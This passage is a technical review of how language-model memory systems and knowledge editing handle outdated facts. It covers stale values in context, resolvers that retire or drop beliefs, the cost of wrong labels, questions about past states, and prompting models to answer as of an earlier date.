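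STALE is weaker evidence about the harm of visible old facts than its scores might suggest. Chao and colleagues did not run the same questions with the old conversation removed, so their results can't show how much the old statement contributed to the errors. In many cases, the model may simply have failed to infer that anything had changed. A system that deletes or archives old beliefs has to make the same inference before it removes the right one. Making that inference in a separate step, as CUPMEM does, helped GPT-4o mini a great deal.

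### Newer models and training

For changes that the text states clearly, better models have largely removed the weakness. Guo and colleagues gave several models 36 prompts, each with 256 old values for one item and a single current value:

| Model | Gave the current value | Gave an old value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with brief reasoning | 4 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
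| GPT-5 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

GPT-5 was much worse at giving the latest values in Chattaraj and Raj's streams, but those tests involved 46 categories instead of one item. Guo and colleagues also tested decisions, such as booking a venue after the requirements had changed. Four reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 5, each found the best option for 88 to 95 of the 96 prompts with the full history. The remaining answers were invalid, cut short or missing, and no valid answer relied on an outdated requirement.

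Newer models still often fail to work out the current state from a long chain of events. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, a log records 2,048 operations that swap items among 16 slots, and the model has to identify what one slot now holds. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 questions right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18. Both got all 40 right when given only the final contents of the slots.

The model needs the history to calculate the answer here, so hiding old values would not be the obvious remedy. In one case, Opus 4.8 traced 210 moves correctly and then misread the next. This was a slip in a long calculation, whereas a model misled by an old address can already see the correct one. In a small trial of four logs, GPT-5.6 Sol got none right at first, but got all four right when a correct summary of the slots appeared before the last 512 operations, with the earlier history still in view. This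 favours storing the current state explicitly, whether or not the system also shows the model the history.

Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, found that models can do better with old facts in view than with a record they have tried to keep current. The test used 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed. The model either read the relevant conversations in full before answering, or read them one at a time, rewrote a note of at most 300 characters after each, and answered from the note alone.

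| Model | Full conversations | Its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

The notes often omitted the fact needed to answer the question. When asked where a woman named Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. The comparison favours full conversations, since there were only about two per question and the notes were very short. But on 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from notes fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew to about 48 conversations, and it stayed at 28% when Patel allowed longer notes of about 7,150 characters.

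Patel also tried to fix the weakness by training Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 invented histories in which facts changed. A program rewarded it for answering with the current value, and the model's average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97 during training. On the 78 real questions, it went from 7 correct answers (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). That score is still low, and the gain comes from a single training run. The training also taught the model to keep better notes, which is a different skill from ignoring old values in its context window.

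In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) trained a model with an added component that detects when a new entry replaces an old one and reduces the attention the old entry receives. The model found the current value 99.5% of the time after five updates and 97.0% after ten, while five other methods stayed below 18%. It had only 793,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than even a small commercial model, so the method may not work as well at full scale.

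Commercial assistants have improved too. Patel cites an OpenAI test of how well its memory updates outdated context, in which the success rate rose from 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1% in 2026. Given this and the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, proactive interference is unlikely to be a permanent limit of language models.

Old values in view remain a practical problem for designers who use small or compressed models to save money. In both *The Memory Trust Gap* and the test with four statements, smaller models followed old values more often. *Compress and Forget* (2026) reports that quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware, makes proactive interference worse. With small or compressed models, it is safer to keep old values out of view unless the question needs them.

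## What it costs to delete or label the wrong belief

A system can hide old values only if its resolver correctly identifies which beliefs are current. If the resolver misses Mara's move, "Boston" stays visible alongside "Dallas". If it wrongly marks "Dallas" as outdated, the model may have no correct address. These mistakes have different consequences, and their frequency depends on how the resolver detects that one belief has replaced another.

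### Why text similarity is a poor guide

Many memory systems search for entries by similarity of meaning, but the same similarity score can't reliably distinguish an entry that replaces a belief from one that rewords it. "The service runs on port 8080" differs from "the service runs on port 8000" by a single digit, while a rewording of the original statement may share few of its words.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, which introduces the memory system MemStrata, scored 98 pairs of statements in this way. Contradictions had an average similarity of 0.81 and duplicates 0.80. The paper measures the overlap with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. Similarity got 0.59 at separating duplicates from all other pairs, which included contradictions, added details and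 new facts. The abstract presents this as the figure for contradictions against duplicates, which the paper doesn't report separately. The nearly equal averages suggest that similarity would do little better than chance at separating those two groups as well.

A very strict threshold doesn't solve the problem. Of the 15 pairs that scored at least 0.98, five were not duplicates, and at least one contradiction got the maximum score of 1. A system that discards near-repeats to save space could therefore discard the news that a fact has changed.

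*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found this failure in a store that several agents share. The store detected only about half of the replacements in 200 pairs of contradictory statements. It missed the others because it had rejected one of the statements, usually as a repeat, before checking for contradictions. It marked the older statement as outdated in all 90 pairs where it accepted both. The test's repetitive wording caused some of the rejections, so the store may reject fewer statements in ordinary text.

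### Fixed rules for replacement

MemStrata replaces similarity with a fixed rule. A language model first splits a statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Mara's home city", "is" and "Austin". The program then looks for a current entry with the same subject and relation:

- If there is none, it stores the statement as a new belief.
- If there is one with the same object, it treats the statement as a repeat.
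- If there is one with a different object, it retires the old entry and stores the new one.

On 90 invented software changes, such as renamed functions, ordinary retrieval gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time when the model had to answer. MemStrata did so at most 3% of the time. Switching off only the replacement rule reduced average accuracy from 99% to 33%.

These tests suited the rule because the old and new statements were identical except for the value. On a set of facts embedded in free prose, the model extracted usable parts in only 44% of cases, and MemStrata scored 62%. A retrieval system that used a language model to rerank its results scored 74%.

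Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories*, tested the rule on real changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Only 130 of 707 fixes, or 18%, changed a single value in a form that MemStrata could handle. On those, MemStrata answered 91% of questions correctly, compared with 57% to 59% for ordinary retrieval. The result may not hold for the other 82% of fixes, and Yadav's company makes MemStrata. Yadav also found that MemStrata had a bug that made it ignore capitals and punctuation when comparing values, so it treated a change from "/API" to "/api" as a repeat and kept the old value.

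Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, wait until a question arrives to apply a fixed rule. On FactConsolidation, where newer facts have higher serial numbers, they had GPT-4o-mini list the facts that matched the question, then used ordinary code to choose the one with the highest number. To see which step mattered, they also had the model choose the fact itself.

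| Method | Average over four history lengths | Longest history |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly from the retrieved facts | 67.2% | 61% |
| Model lists matching facts, then chooses the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| Model lists matching facts, then code chooses the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the improvement came from listing the matching facts before choosing. Once the model had a clean list, it could usually find the highest number without code. The method showed no advantage on 45 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, answering 26 correctly while the direct method answered 29. One of the questions it missed was about the previous status, but the rule always returns the latest.

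### Reversals and misfiled facts

Simple rules can fail when a value changes and then changes back. Suppose Mara says she lives in Boston, later says she lives in Austin, and then moves back and says she lives in Boston. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) tested a resolver that sorts statements by date and discards exact repeats. It would discard Mara's last message as a repeat of her first, leaving Austin as the latest city. MemStrata also begins by discarding exact repeats, so it could make the same mistake unless it compares new statements only with current ones.

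Vinayaka's rule labelled 81% of memories correctly, but removing the ones it labelled outdated improved three models' accuracy by only 0 to 2.6 points. A second version, which sent suspicious histories to a language model, raised the gain to 9.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.2 for Claude Sonnet, but only to 0.9 for GPT-4o-mini. Correct labels help most on questions about reversals. With perfect labels, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 34 such questions rose from 47% to 88%.

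A rule can also file two unrelated facts in the same place. *Ground Truth First* gives the example of a system that stored a permanent allergy under "health state", where a record of a passing cold then superseded it. *TASK Memory* (2026) reports that when a rule used only a memory's filing location, it wrongly retired 47% of the memories in a collection about one subject.

In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) measured the effects of two filing errors. In a missed merge, the system files a new value separately from the old one, so both are treated as current. In a false merge, the system files a new value under a different fact and retires that fact.

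| Error rate | Missed merges: questions for which the prompt contained an outdated value | False merges: questions whose current value had been lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 22.5% |

Missed merges affected more questions, but they leave the current value in the store, where the model may still find and choose it. After a false merge, nothing in the prompt shows that a value is missing.

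Language models misfiled more facts than a fixed rule did, which is more dangerous than missing them. The four models that Deng and Sinchaisri tested each misfiled between 13 and 93 facts, while the rule misfiled none but missed 245. The models recognised at least 98% of the facts that needed filing, compared with 81% for the rule. Yet only 56% to 64% of the resulting prompts contained the current value without an outdated one or one about the wrong person, compared with 78% with the rule.

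The fixed rule had a list of possible categories, which a real assistant often lacks. When models had to invent their own categories for LongMemEval conversations, they put the old and new values in the same category for at most 2 of 32 questions. Showing them the existing categories helped slightly but also made them reuse categories for unrelated facts much more often.

When 30% of the histories arrived out of order, the share of prompts free of these errors fell by 13 percentage points. Sorting the statements by their stated dates instead of their arrival times eliminated the drop.

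### How wrong labels affect answers

Vinayaka's main experiments split a memory system into three parts: a resolver that labels each memory as current or outdated, an assembly step that decides which memories and labels go into the prompt, and a generator, a language model that answers from that prompt. Most systems combine these parts, which makes it hard to tell whether a better answer comes from better labels or from better use of them. The experiments measure how resolver errors affect the final answer.

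Vinayaka built a test called ValidityMem-530, which has 530 questions, each with about ten candidate memories. The memories come from templates and cover simple replacements, expired facts, reversals and questions about the past. One policy for assembling the memories shows the model all of them, unmarked. Another shows all of them with status tags, sorted by status. A third policy drops memories labelled superseded or expired, but keeps uncertain ones, and keeps historical ones if the question is about the past.

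With perfect labels, dropping outdated memories helped every model:

| Model | Everything shown unmarked | Outdated memories dropped | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.0% | 77.5% | 17.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.8% | 76.0% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 58.3% | 81.7% | 23.4 |

The gain came from removing text, since adding headings and bullet points without removing anything made no clear difference. The largest model gained most, which is surprising because stronger models usually handle outdated facts in the prompt better. Vinayaka had turned off Sonnet's step-by-step reasoning, which may have made it harder for the model to resolve the contradictions.

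Vinayaka then replaced correct labels with wrong ones at random, using 204 of the questions. For GPT-4o-mini, which scored 62.3% on them with everything unmarked, the changes in accuracy were as follows:

| Labels that were correct | Change with tags, in points | Change with dropping, in points | Questions for which dropping removed a needed current fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +15.7 | +18.1 | 0% |
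| 89.4% | +9.3 | +10.8 | 5.4% |
| 83.2% | +5.4 | +7.4 | 9.3% |
| 73.7% | −2.0 | +1.5 | 16.7% |
| 61.2% | −11.8 | −9.8 | 25.5% |
| 54.7% | −11.8 | −12.3 | 27.9% |

In a separate run with all three models, dropping lowered scores by about 18 points at the lowest label accuracy. GPT-4o-mini lost 18.1 points, compared with 12.3 in the earlier run, so the result depends partly on which labels are wrong. Dropping stopped helping once label accuracy fell to between 67% and 76%, depending on the model.

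Tagging beliefs as outdated did nearly as much harm as dropping them, even though tagging kept every current fact in the prompt. A wrong tag can keep the model from using a correct fact in its prompt. Tagging was not the best policy in any row of the table. Dropping did better when the labels were good, and showing everything unmarked did better when they were poor. Vinayaka tested tags on only one small model, so a stronger one might use them better or discount a tag that looks wrong.

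Vinayaka introduced the two kinds of mistake separately in a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 150 questions. When errors in 20% of the relevant labels caused outdated facts to be kept, the dropping policy still gained 18.0 points over showing everything. When errors in 20% caused current facts to be removed, it gained only 4.7. At 40%, the policy gained 10.7 points with outdated facts wrongly kept and lost 3.3 with current facts wrongly removed. A model that sees both the old and the current fact may still choose correctly, which it can't do if the current fact has been removed.

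In these experiments, "dropping" means leaving a memory out of the prompt, so the losses apply to archiving as much as to deletion.

### How far the results extend

Real resolvers tend to fail on particular kinds of history, such as reversals, rather than at random, so two resolvers with the same label accuracy can affect answers very differently. The 204 questions were also the first 34 of each type in the file, not a random sample. A designer therefore couldn't use the break-even points of 67% to 76% as thresholds for another system.

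Vinayaka also tried the dropping policy on FactConsolidation. On questions that need several facts in sequence, dropping initially lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 9% to 4%. The extraction step had grouped different facts together, so the program kept only the highest-numbered fact in each group and discarded others that the question needed. When the model first split each question into parts, dropping raised accuracy from 14% to 28%. However, Vinayaka had refined the extraction prompt on the same questions.

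A replication on 100 new questions, with the prompts fixed in advance, was inconclusive. Dropping gained 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 8. The extraction step found the evidence needed for only 26% of the questions, so dropping had few chances to help or harm.

The same trade-off appears in more natural conversations. Qin and Lu removed messages that appeared superseded for the 78 LongMemEval questions about changed facts. The share of outdated answers fell from 23.6% to 10.9%, but accuracy also fell, from 69.2% to 65.4%, because some of the removed messages contained evidence the model still needed. With only 78 questions, the drop in accuracy could be chance.

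### Weighing the two mistakes

A designer can combine these considerations in a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a belief is outdated, K the cost of keeping it in view if it is outdated, and D the cost of dropping it if it is still current. Keeping it costs p × K on average, and dropping it costs (1 − p) × D. Dropping is therefore cheaper when:

p > D / (D + K)

Suppose an assistant orders Mara's lunch and has a note that she is vegetarian. If the note is outdated, keeping it costs $10, because she gets a meal she likes less. If it is still true, dropping it costs $30, because she needs a new meal. The assistant should drop the note only if it is more than 75% likely to be outdated. At 80%, keeping it costs $8 on average and dropping it costs $6. At 60%, keeping it costs $6 and dropping it costs $12.

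For a penicillin allergy, wrongly dropping the entry might do 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly keeping it. The confidence threshold for dropping it then rises to 99.9%, which no resolver described here could reliably meet. A single threshold for every kind of belief would either leave trivial entries in view for too long or remove ones that are dangerous to lose too soon.

The assistant could also ask Mara. If she is sure to know the answer, asking is worthwhile when it costs less than the cheaper of the two options, which costs $6 on average in the 80% case. If the note is 99% likely to be outdated, dropping it costs 30 cents on average, so the question is probably not worth her time.

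*ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) uses the same comparison to decide when an agent should use an action to recheck a stored fact. In a simulated world where paths closed and settings changed without notice, an agent that never rechecked facts succeeded on 51.1% of the relevant steps. Filtering out every outdated fact, with perfect knowledge of which ones were outdated, raised this only to 53.8%, because the agent still didn't know the new values. Rechecking selected facts raised it to 71.9%, with at most 12 checks per 100 steps. In another test, success fell by 5 points when the system assumed that changes were permanent, since some facts later became true again.

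The rule needs a realistic estimate of p. If a resolver is right only 60% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, the assistant will drop Mara's note when it should keep it. Vinayaka avoided estimating p by comparing dropping with showing everything without labels on 102 calibration questions, then using whichever worked better. Across six levels of label error, this method scored 65.5% on 102 other questions, compared with 64.1% for always dropping and 56.9% for never dropping. The best possible choice at each level would have scored 66.2%. The method got only 9 more answers right out of 612 than always dropping, and it requires test questions with known answers that resemble those the system will face. For designers who have no such questions, Vinayaka recommends showing everything without labels.

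A resolver can also leave a conflict undecided. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a store that scores competing claims by their recency, their evidence and their source's record. If the scores are within 0.05 of each other, the store leaves the existing claim active and keeps the new one as a pending alternative. On a set of real questions, it rejected a correct claim in 3.9% of decisions, compared with 12.2% for a store that always accepted the latest claim. On synthetic data, the rates were 12.7% and 23.3%.

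Because of this caution, the system decided only 21% of the real conflicts and 58% of the synthetic ones, compared with 89% and 97% for the store that always accepted the latest claim. If every undecided conflict counts as an error, the system's accuracy on the synthetic data was 39.9%, compared with 56.8% for the simpler store. Leaving a conflict undecided is therefore most useful when a person or a later message can settle it.

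*MEMOIR* (2026) describes a cautious procedure for retiring a memory without deleting it. An older memory becomes a candidate when it is highly similar to a newer one. A separate detector must also find signs of a contradiction between the two. A language model then judges the pair under three different prompts, and the system retires the older memory only if at least two of the three verdicts are that the newer one replaces it.

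## Answering questions about the past from memory and from model weights

Keeping a retired belief is useful only if the system can later find it and use it to answer a question about the past. Such questions come in three kinds, which Mara's moves illustrate:

| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What was true then? | Where did Mara live on 15 February? | Dallas |
| What changed, and when? | When did Mara leave Boston, and where did she go? | On 1 February, to Dallas |
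| What could one have known then? | Going by the information available on 15 February, where did Mara live? | Boston |

A system needs the employer's correction of 20 March to say where Mara really was on 15 February. But it has to ignore that correction when someone asks what anyone could have known on that day, for instance to judge whether posting a letter to Boston was reasonable. The system itself may have believed something else at the time, because it can overlook evidence it already has.

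### Scoring the present and the past separately

A single accuracy score can hide a system's failure on one kind of question. Shi, Tang and Tung (2026) therefore scored questions about the present and the past separately in *A-TMA*. They inserted 400 changes in users' circumstances into ten long conversations, always placing the old value well before the new one. After each conversation ended, they asked for both values. A small model answered from five retrieved memories.

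They also built A-TMA, a layer that designers can add to an existing memory system. It works in three steps:

1. **Mark the change.** When a new memory arrives, a small model picks out old memories on the same topic that may conflict with it. A second model judges each pair. If the new memory replaces the old one, A-TMA marks the old one as superseded and links the two.
2. **Work out which state the question concerns.** Simple rules look for words about time or change. A-TMA then follows the links from the search results, so a question about the past can reach "Boston" even if the search found only "Dallas".
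3. **Label the evidence.** The prompt gives each memory a role, such as current, historical or transition, and tells the model to answer from the state that the question asks about.

| Memory system | Store held both values | Correct about the present | Correct about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0.7% | 25.8% | 11.7% |
| InsideOut | 100% | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| InsideOut with A-TMA | 100% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
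| Graphiti | 100% | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Graphiti with A-TMA | 100% | 72.0% | 55.0% |
| A-Mem | 100% | 81.2% | 76.2% |
| A-Mem with A-TMA | 100% | 86.0% | 77.5% |

Mem0 rarely kept both the old and new values, so its poor score on questions about the past was expected. InsideOut kept both every time and scored even lower. It condenses conversations into a profile of the user, which can make old values hard to retrieve. A store has to keep an old value to answer questions about it, but keeping it is far from enough.

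Adding A-TMA to Graphiti raised accuracy on questions about the present by 24 points and slightly lowered accuracy on questions about the past. The combined score alone, which rose by 11 points, would not have shown that difference. The test provides less evidence about dated facts than it might seem to, because about half of the changes were later remarks that qualified a hobby or preference, and only about one in twenty was a plain change over time, such as a new job or address.

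Shi and colleagues didn't ask about the changes themselves. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, did. They took 635 facts about 20 users and asked for the current state of each fact, an earlier state, and how it had changed. They repeated the questions at up to eight points as the conversations grew. These are average scores for the last two points:

| System | Current state | Earlier state | How it changed |
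|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG-v2, which searches a graph of the text | 45.4% | 50.9% | 13.4% |
| Mem-T, an agent that manages its own memory | 40.4% | 47.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, reading the conversation directly | 32.7% | 44.2% | 6.7% |
| Mem0 | 31.5% | 29.7% | 8.2% |

The highest score in the main comparison on questions about change was Mem-T's 19.8%. Qwen3.5-35B had scored 49.0% on these questions at the first two points, so they became harder as the history grew. Nine of the 13 systems did better on earlier states than on current ones, which fits the tendency of language models to recall first values better than later ones. But 348 of the 635 facts never changed, so the averages only roughly measure how systems handle superseded beliefs.

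To describe a change, a system has to bring two values together and put them in order. Long and colleagues checked whether poor search explained the failures. For 279 of 300 sampled questions, a simple search found the session that contained the evidence. Yet the 13 systems got 69% to 88% of those 279 questions wrong. When Long and colleagues gave a model the relevant facts directly, it answered more than 80% of the failed questions correctly. This task was easier because it also removed the surrounding conversation, but the result is another reason to record a move in one dated sentence instead of two separate entries.

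The benefit of a separate history also depends on the model that reads it. In *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents*, a small Qwen model scored 47.5 on questions about the sequence of events when it used the paper's memory system, and 20.0 when it read as much of the raw medical record as would fit. For GPT-5, the scores were 50.0 and 45.0. On questions about how a patient's condition had developed, GPT-5 did better with the raw record, scoring 28.9 against 24.8. A strong model may find details in the raw record that the memory system failed to extract or retrieve.

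### When the past intrudes

A system that keeps the past can also bring it up when the question concerns the present. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, measure this with a benchmark called Memora, in which simulated users talk to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter. Each question has a list of current facts that the answer must reflect and, where relevant, a list of outdated ones that it must leave out. The score is:

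score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − A))

P is the share of current facts that the answer reflects, and A is the share of outdated facts that it avoids. The weight λ is the share of all facts on the lists that are outdated. Suppose a user asks for a book, and the answer should reflect three current tastes and avoid an abandoned one. An answer that reflects two of the three but also recommends something from the abandoned genre scores 2/3 − 1/4, or about 0.42. It would score 0.67 on a test that checked only for current facts.

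Uddin and colleagues summed scores from three types of task, for a maximum of 300 points. The average penalty for six memory systems rose from 18.2 points for a week of conversation to 29.5 for three months. For four language models that read the conversations directly, without extra reasoning, it fell from 32.6 to 17.8. Uddin and colleagues attribute the fall to limited context windows, which excluded old facts along with current ones. Readers therefore need to consider the penalty together with the share of current facts that a system gets right.

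Memora has no questions about what used to be true, so a system that had deleted every outdated fact could still get a perfect score, and a designer who tested only with Memora would have no reason to keep a history. Testing only with questions about the past would give the designer no reason to keep outdated facts out of other answers.

### How an edit replaces a fact in the weights

A model's weights rarely contain a private person's address, but they hold many public facts that change. Knowledge editing treats such a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the object for the subject "Toronto" and the relation "mayor" was "John Tory" until he left office in February 2023, and became "Olivia Chow" when she took over that July.

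Several editing methods treat part of the model as a lookup table. When the model reads "Toronto", an early layer receives one pattern of numbers, the key, and returns another, the value. Later layers use the value to produce an answer. The editor first works out a value that would make the model answer "Olivia Chow", then adjusts the layer's weights so that the key for Toronto returns it. But "Who was mayor of Toronto in 2020?" uses almost the same key, so after the edit the model may wrongly answer "Olivia Chow" to that question too.

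Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, turned this problem into a formal task. Like Katsuno and Mendelzon, they distinguish correcting a mistake from recording a change in the world, and they argue that only a correction should displace the old fact. They add a start and an end to each fact and write an edit as:

(s, r, o, t_s, t_u) → (s, r, o\*, t_s\*, t_u\*)

Here s is the subject, r is the relation, and o and o\* are the old and new objects, each with its start and end dates. After an edit that records a new mayor, the model should name the current mayor, the previous mayor, and the mayor in any given year.

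To test this, Yin and colleagues built AToKe from 8,820 chains of dated facts, such as the successive holders of an office. They kept only chains containing a fact that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could already recall, and started each edit from the most recent such fact. They also added an invented future fact to each chain so there would always be something new to learn.

The editors learned new facts well but lost the old ones. Yin and colleagues then tried METO, a procedure that works with any of these editors. It asks the unedited model what it believes, then writes both the old fact and the new one into the weights with their dates. It also trains the model to complete sentences such as "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" with the right years. The table shows accuracy on questions that gave dates, after a single edit:

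| Editor | New fact, editor alone | New fact, with METO | Old fact, editor alone | Old fact, with METO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.47% | 83.26% | 1.73% | 30.14% |
| ROME | 99.99% | 99.95% | 2.41% | 20.25% |
| MEMIT | 99.66% | 86.40% | 2.22% | 30.31% |

Accuracy fell further with repeated edits. After a chain of edits, the editing methods alone correctly answered fewer than 0.3% of questions about earlier facts. With METO, they correctly answered 16% to 22%. Questions about the "previous" holder that gave no date were usually harder, because the model also had to work out the order of events.

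METO's results are better described as rewriting the past than as preserving it. The procedure needs the old fact before the editor overwrites it. If an ordinary edit had already replaced John Tory with Olivia Chow, the model would probably give Chow when asked for its present belief, and Tory's name would have to come from another source.

Editing may not have caused every wrong answer about the past. Yin and colleagues don't report a score for the unedited model on the same dated questions, and on a later benchmark, unedited GPT-J answered only 7.4% of such questions correctly. A model may store the fact that John Tory was mayor but be unable to connect it to 2020.

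### Where the date takes effect

*PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used causal tracing to study how Llama 3 8B handles dates internally. This method compares three runs of the model. The first run is normal. The second adds noise to either the subject or the date, which disrupts the answer. The third keeps the noise but restores the internal state at one position and layer to its value in the normal run. If the right answer becomes much more likely, that state helped to produce it. The results were averaged over 500 facts that the model knew.

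The model seemed to retrieve the subject first, without regard to the date. Restoring the subject had its largest effect in layers 4 to 8, where the state at the subject's last word was almost the same whether the prompt gave an old or a new date (a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the two states point in the same direction). Information about the date travelled separately to the end of the prompt, where it affected the answer in later layers.

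Huang and colleagues conclude that an editor can't store different answers for different dates at the subject's position. If an edit changes a layer's weights by ΔW, and the keys for the new and old dates are k_new and k_old, then:

‖ΔW k_new − ΔW k_old‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ × ‖k_new − k_old‖

The right-hand side is small when the keys are nearly identical, so the edit has nearly the same effect for both dates.

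PRISM Edit therefore stores one value that the later layers can read in different ways. For Toronto, it searches for a value that leads to "Olivia Chow" with a recent date, "John Tory" with an earlier date, and "Olivia Chow" with no date. It does so by minimising:

L = L_new + 2 × L_old + 2 × L_bare + Ω

Each of the first three terms measures how unlikely the right answer to one type of prompt is under the model (its negative log-probability). A "bare" prompt is one without a date. Ω discourages changes that would disturb other knowledge. PRISM Edit then writes the value into the early layers and relies on the rest of the model to apply the date.

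A further experiment by Huang and colleagues supported this account but complicated the timing. In an edited model, they blocked the end of the prompt from reading the date in certain layers. Blocking layers 2 to 8 reduced the share of facts for which the model got both dated answers right from 74% to 23%, while answers to undated questions stayed the same. Blocking layers 9 to 15, where tracing had shown the strongest flow of date information, made almost no difference. The model apparently has to pick up the date early, even though the date shapes the answer later.

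For the main test, they built TimeConflict, a set of 22,708 real changes covering 24 relations, and edited 1,000 of them into Llama 3:

| Method | Current answer, with date | Old answer, with date | Current answer, no date | Both dated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 9.5% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| MEMIT | 11.9% | 13.4% | 14.9% | 4.0% |
| METO | 30.5% | 39.7% | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 49.6% | 34.1% | 19.4% |
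| PRISM Edit | 59.2% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 37.4% |

PRISM Edit nearly doubled the best previous score for getting both dated answers right, but it still failed on more than 60% of the facts. The unedited model (first row) gave the old answer only 15.7% of the time, so many of the old answers it gave after editing must have been added by PRISM Edit. Someone had to supply those answers and their dates, so a good record already existed outside the model.

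The results for GPT-J weaken the claim that separate edits can't work. AlphaEdit, which wrote the old and new answers as two edits, got both dated answers right for 95.3% of the facts, compared with 97.7% for PRISM Edit. Similar keys may make separate edits difficult in some models, but they evidently don't always prevent them from working. PRISM Edit had a clearer advantage on undated questions, giving the current answer 91.2% of the time, compared with 48.0% for AlphaEdit.

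Both research groups tested whether a model could name the right holder for a given date, but neither asked it to explain what had changed and when. Huang and colleagues also limited their tests to one old and one new answer, with dates given by year, so Mara's three cities would go beyond what they tried.

### Answering as of an earlier date

Asking what one could have known in the past poses the opposite problem, because the model must avoid using later information that it has. If a model could ignore all information from after a chosen date, researchers could test its forecasting on past events instead of waiting for new ones.

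Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can ignore later knowledge when instructed to. They told nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 and to estimate probabilities for 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before every model's stated training cutoff, while the other 276 became known only after all the cutoffs. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both groups.

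Li and colleagues used the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contains so much about elections and wars.

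Models could leave the outcome out of their written reasoning and still make forecasts that reflected it. Among models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the explanations contained no reference to later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.097 against 0.067.

To check whether the later questions were just harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose stated cutoff was September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions beyond both cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, which points to hidden knowledge as the cause of its earlier advantage.

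Other researchers have tested whether models at least answer as if they didn't know about later events. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) introduced prompts that set an artificial cutoff, along with 689 questions whose answers depend on a later event that the questions don't mention. For example, someone might ask, as of December 2019, whether air travel would grow the following year. The model has to answer without using its knowledge of the pandemic.

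*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that such indirect questions were the hardest. With a plain instruction, GPT-4o gave the right answer for the earlier date on 50.5% of them. Asking it to think step by step lowered this to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later events. Accuracy was 66.4% when the model was told to first state its cutoff in one sentence and then recall relevant facts from before that date.

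The same two steps raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 72.0% to 89.5% on a set of 900 historical events. This test asked whether a named event had ever happened, with the cutoff set zero to nine years before it, so the right answer was always "no". A model that said "no" to everything would have scored 100%. The result shows that better prompts make models follow the instruction more often, but it doesn't show that the models reason as someone at the time would have.

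A memory store with record times can handle Mara's case, because a query can exclude everything recorded after 15 February and the model's weights contain nothing about her. If she were a senator, the weights might contain the information that the query excluded. To answer using only what was known in January 2023, it would be safer to use a model released before then. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends relying on release dates because a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. Keeping old models is the closest equivalent to archiving past beliefs stored in weights, although an older model will usually also be less capable.

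### Which questions survive deletion

A store that keeps only "Dallas" has lost Mara's earlier homes. An entry that reads "Dallas, since 1 February" also shows when she arrived, but not where she came from. Anything else has to come from material that the deletion missed, such as the original messages or a summary.

Deletion makes it especially hard to correctly answer questions about what someone could have known at the time. On 1 April, the entry that people could have used on 15 February is gone, and the only one left was not available then. A system that relies on the remaining entry will judge the letter to Boston a careless mistake.

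Deleting outdated beliefs is less of a problem for public facts, because a model may still know from its training who was mayor of Toronto in 2020. But an unedited Llama 3 got only 15.7% of old answers right on TimeConflict, so it would be a poor substitute for a dated record.

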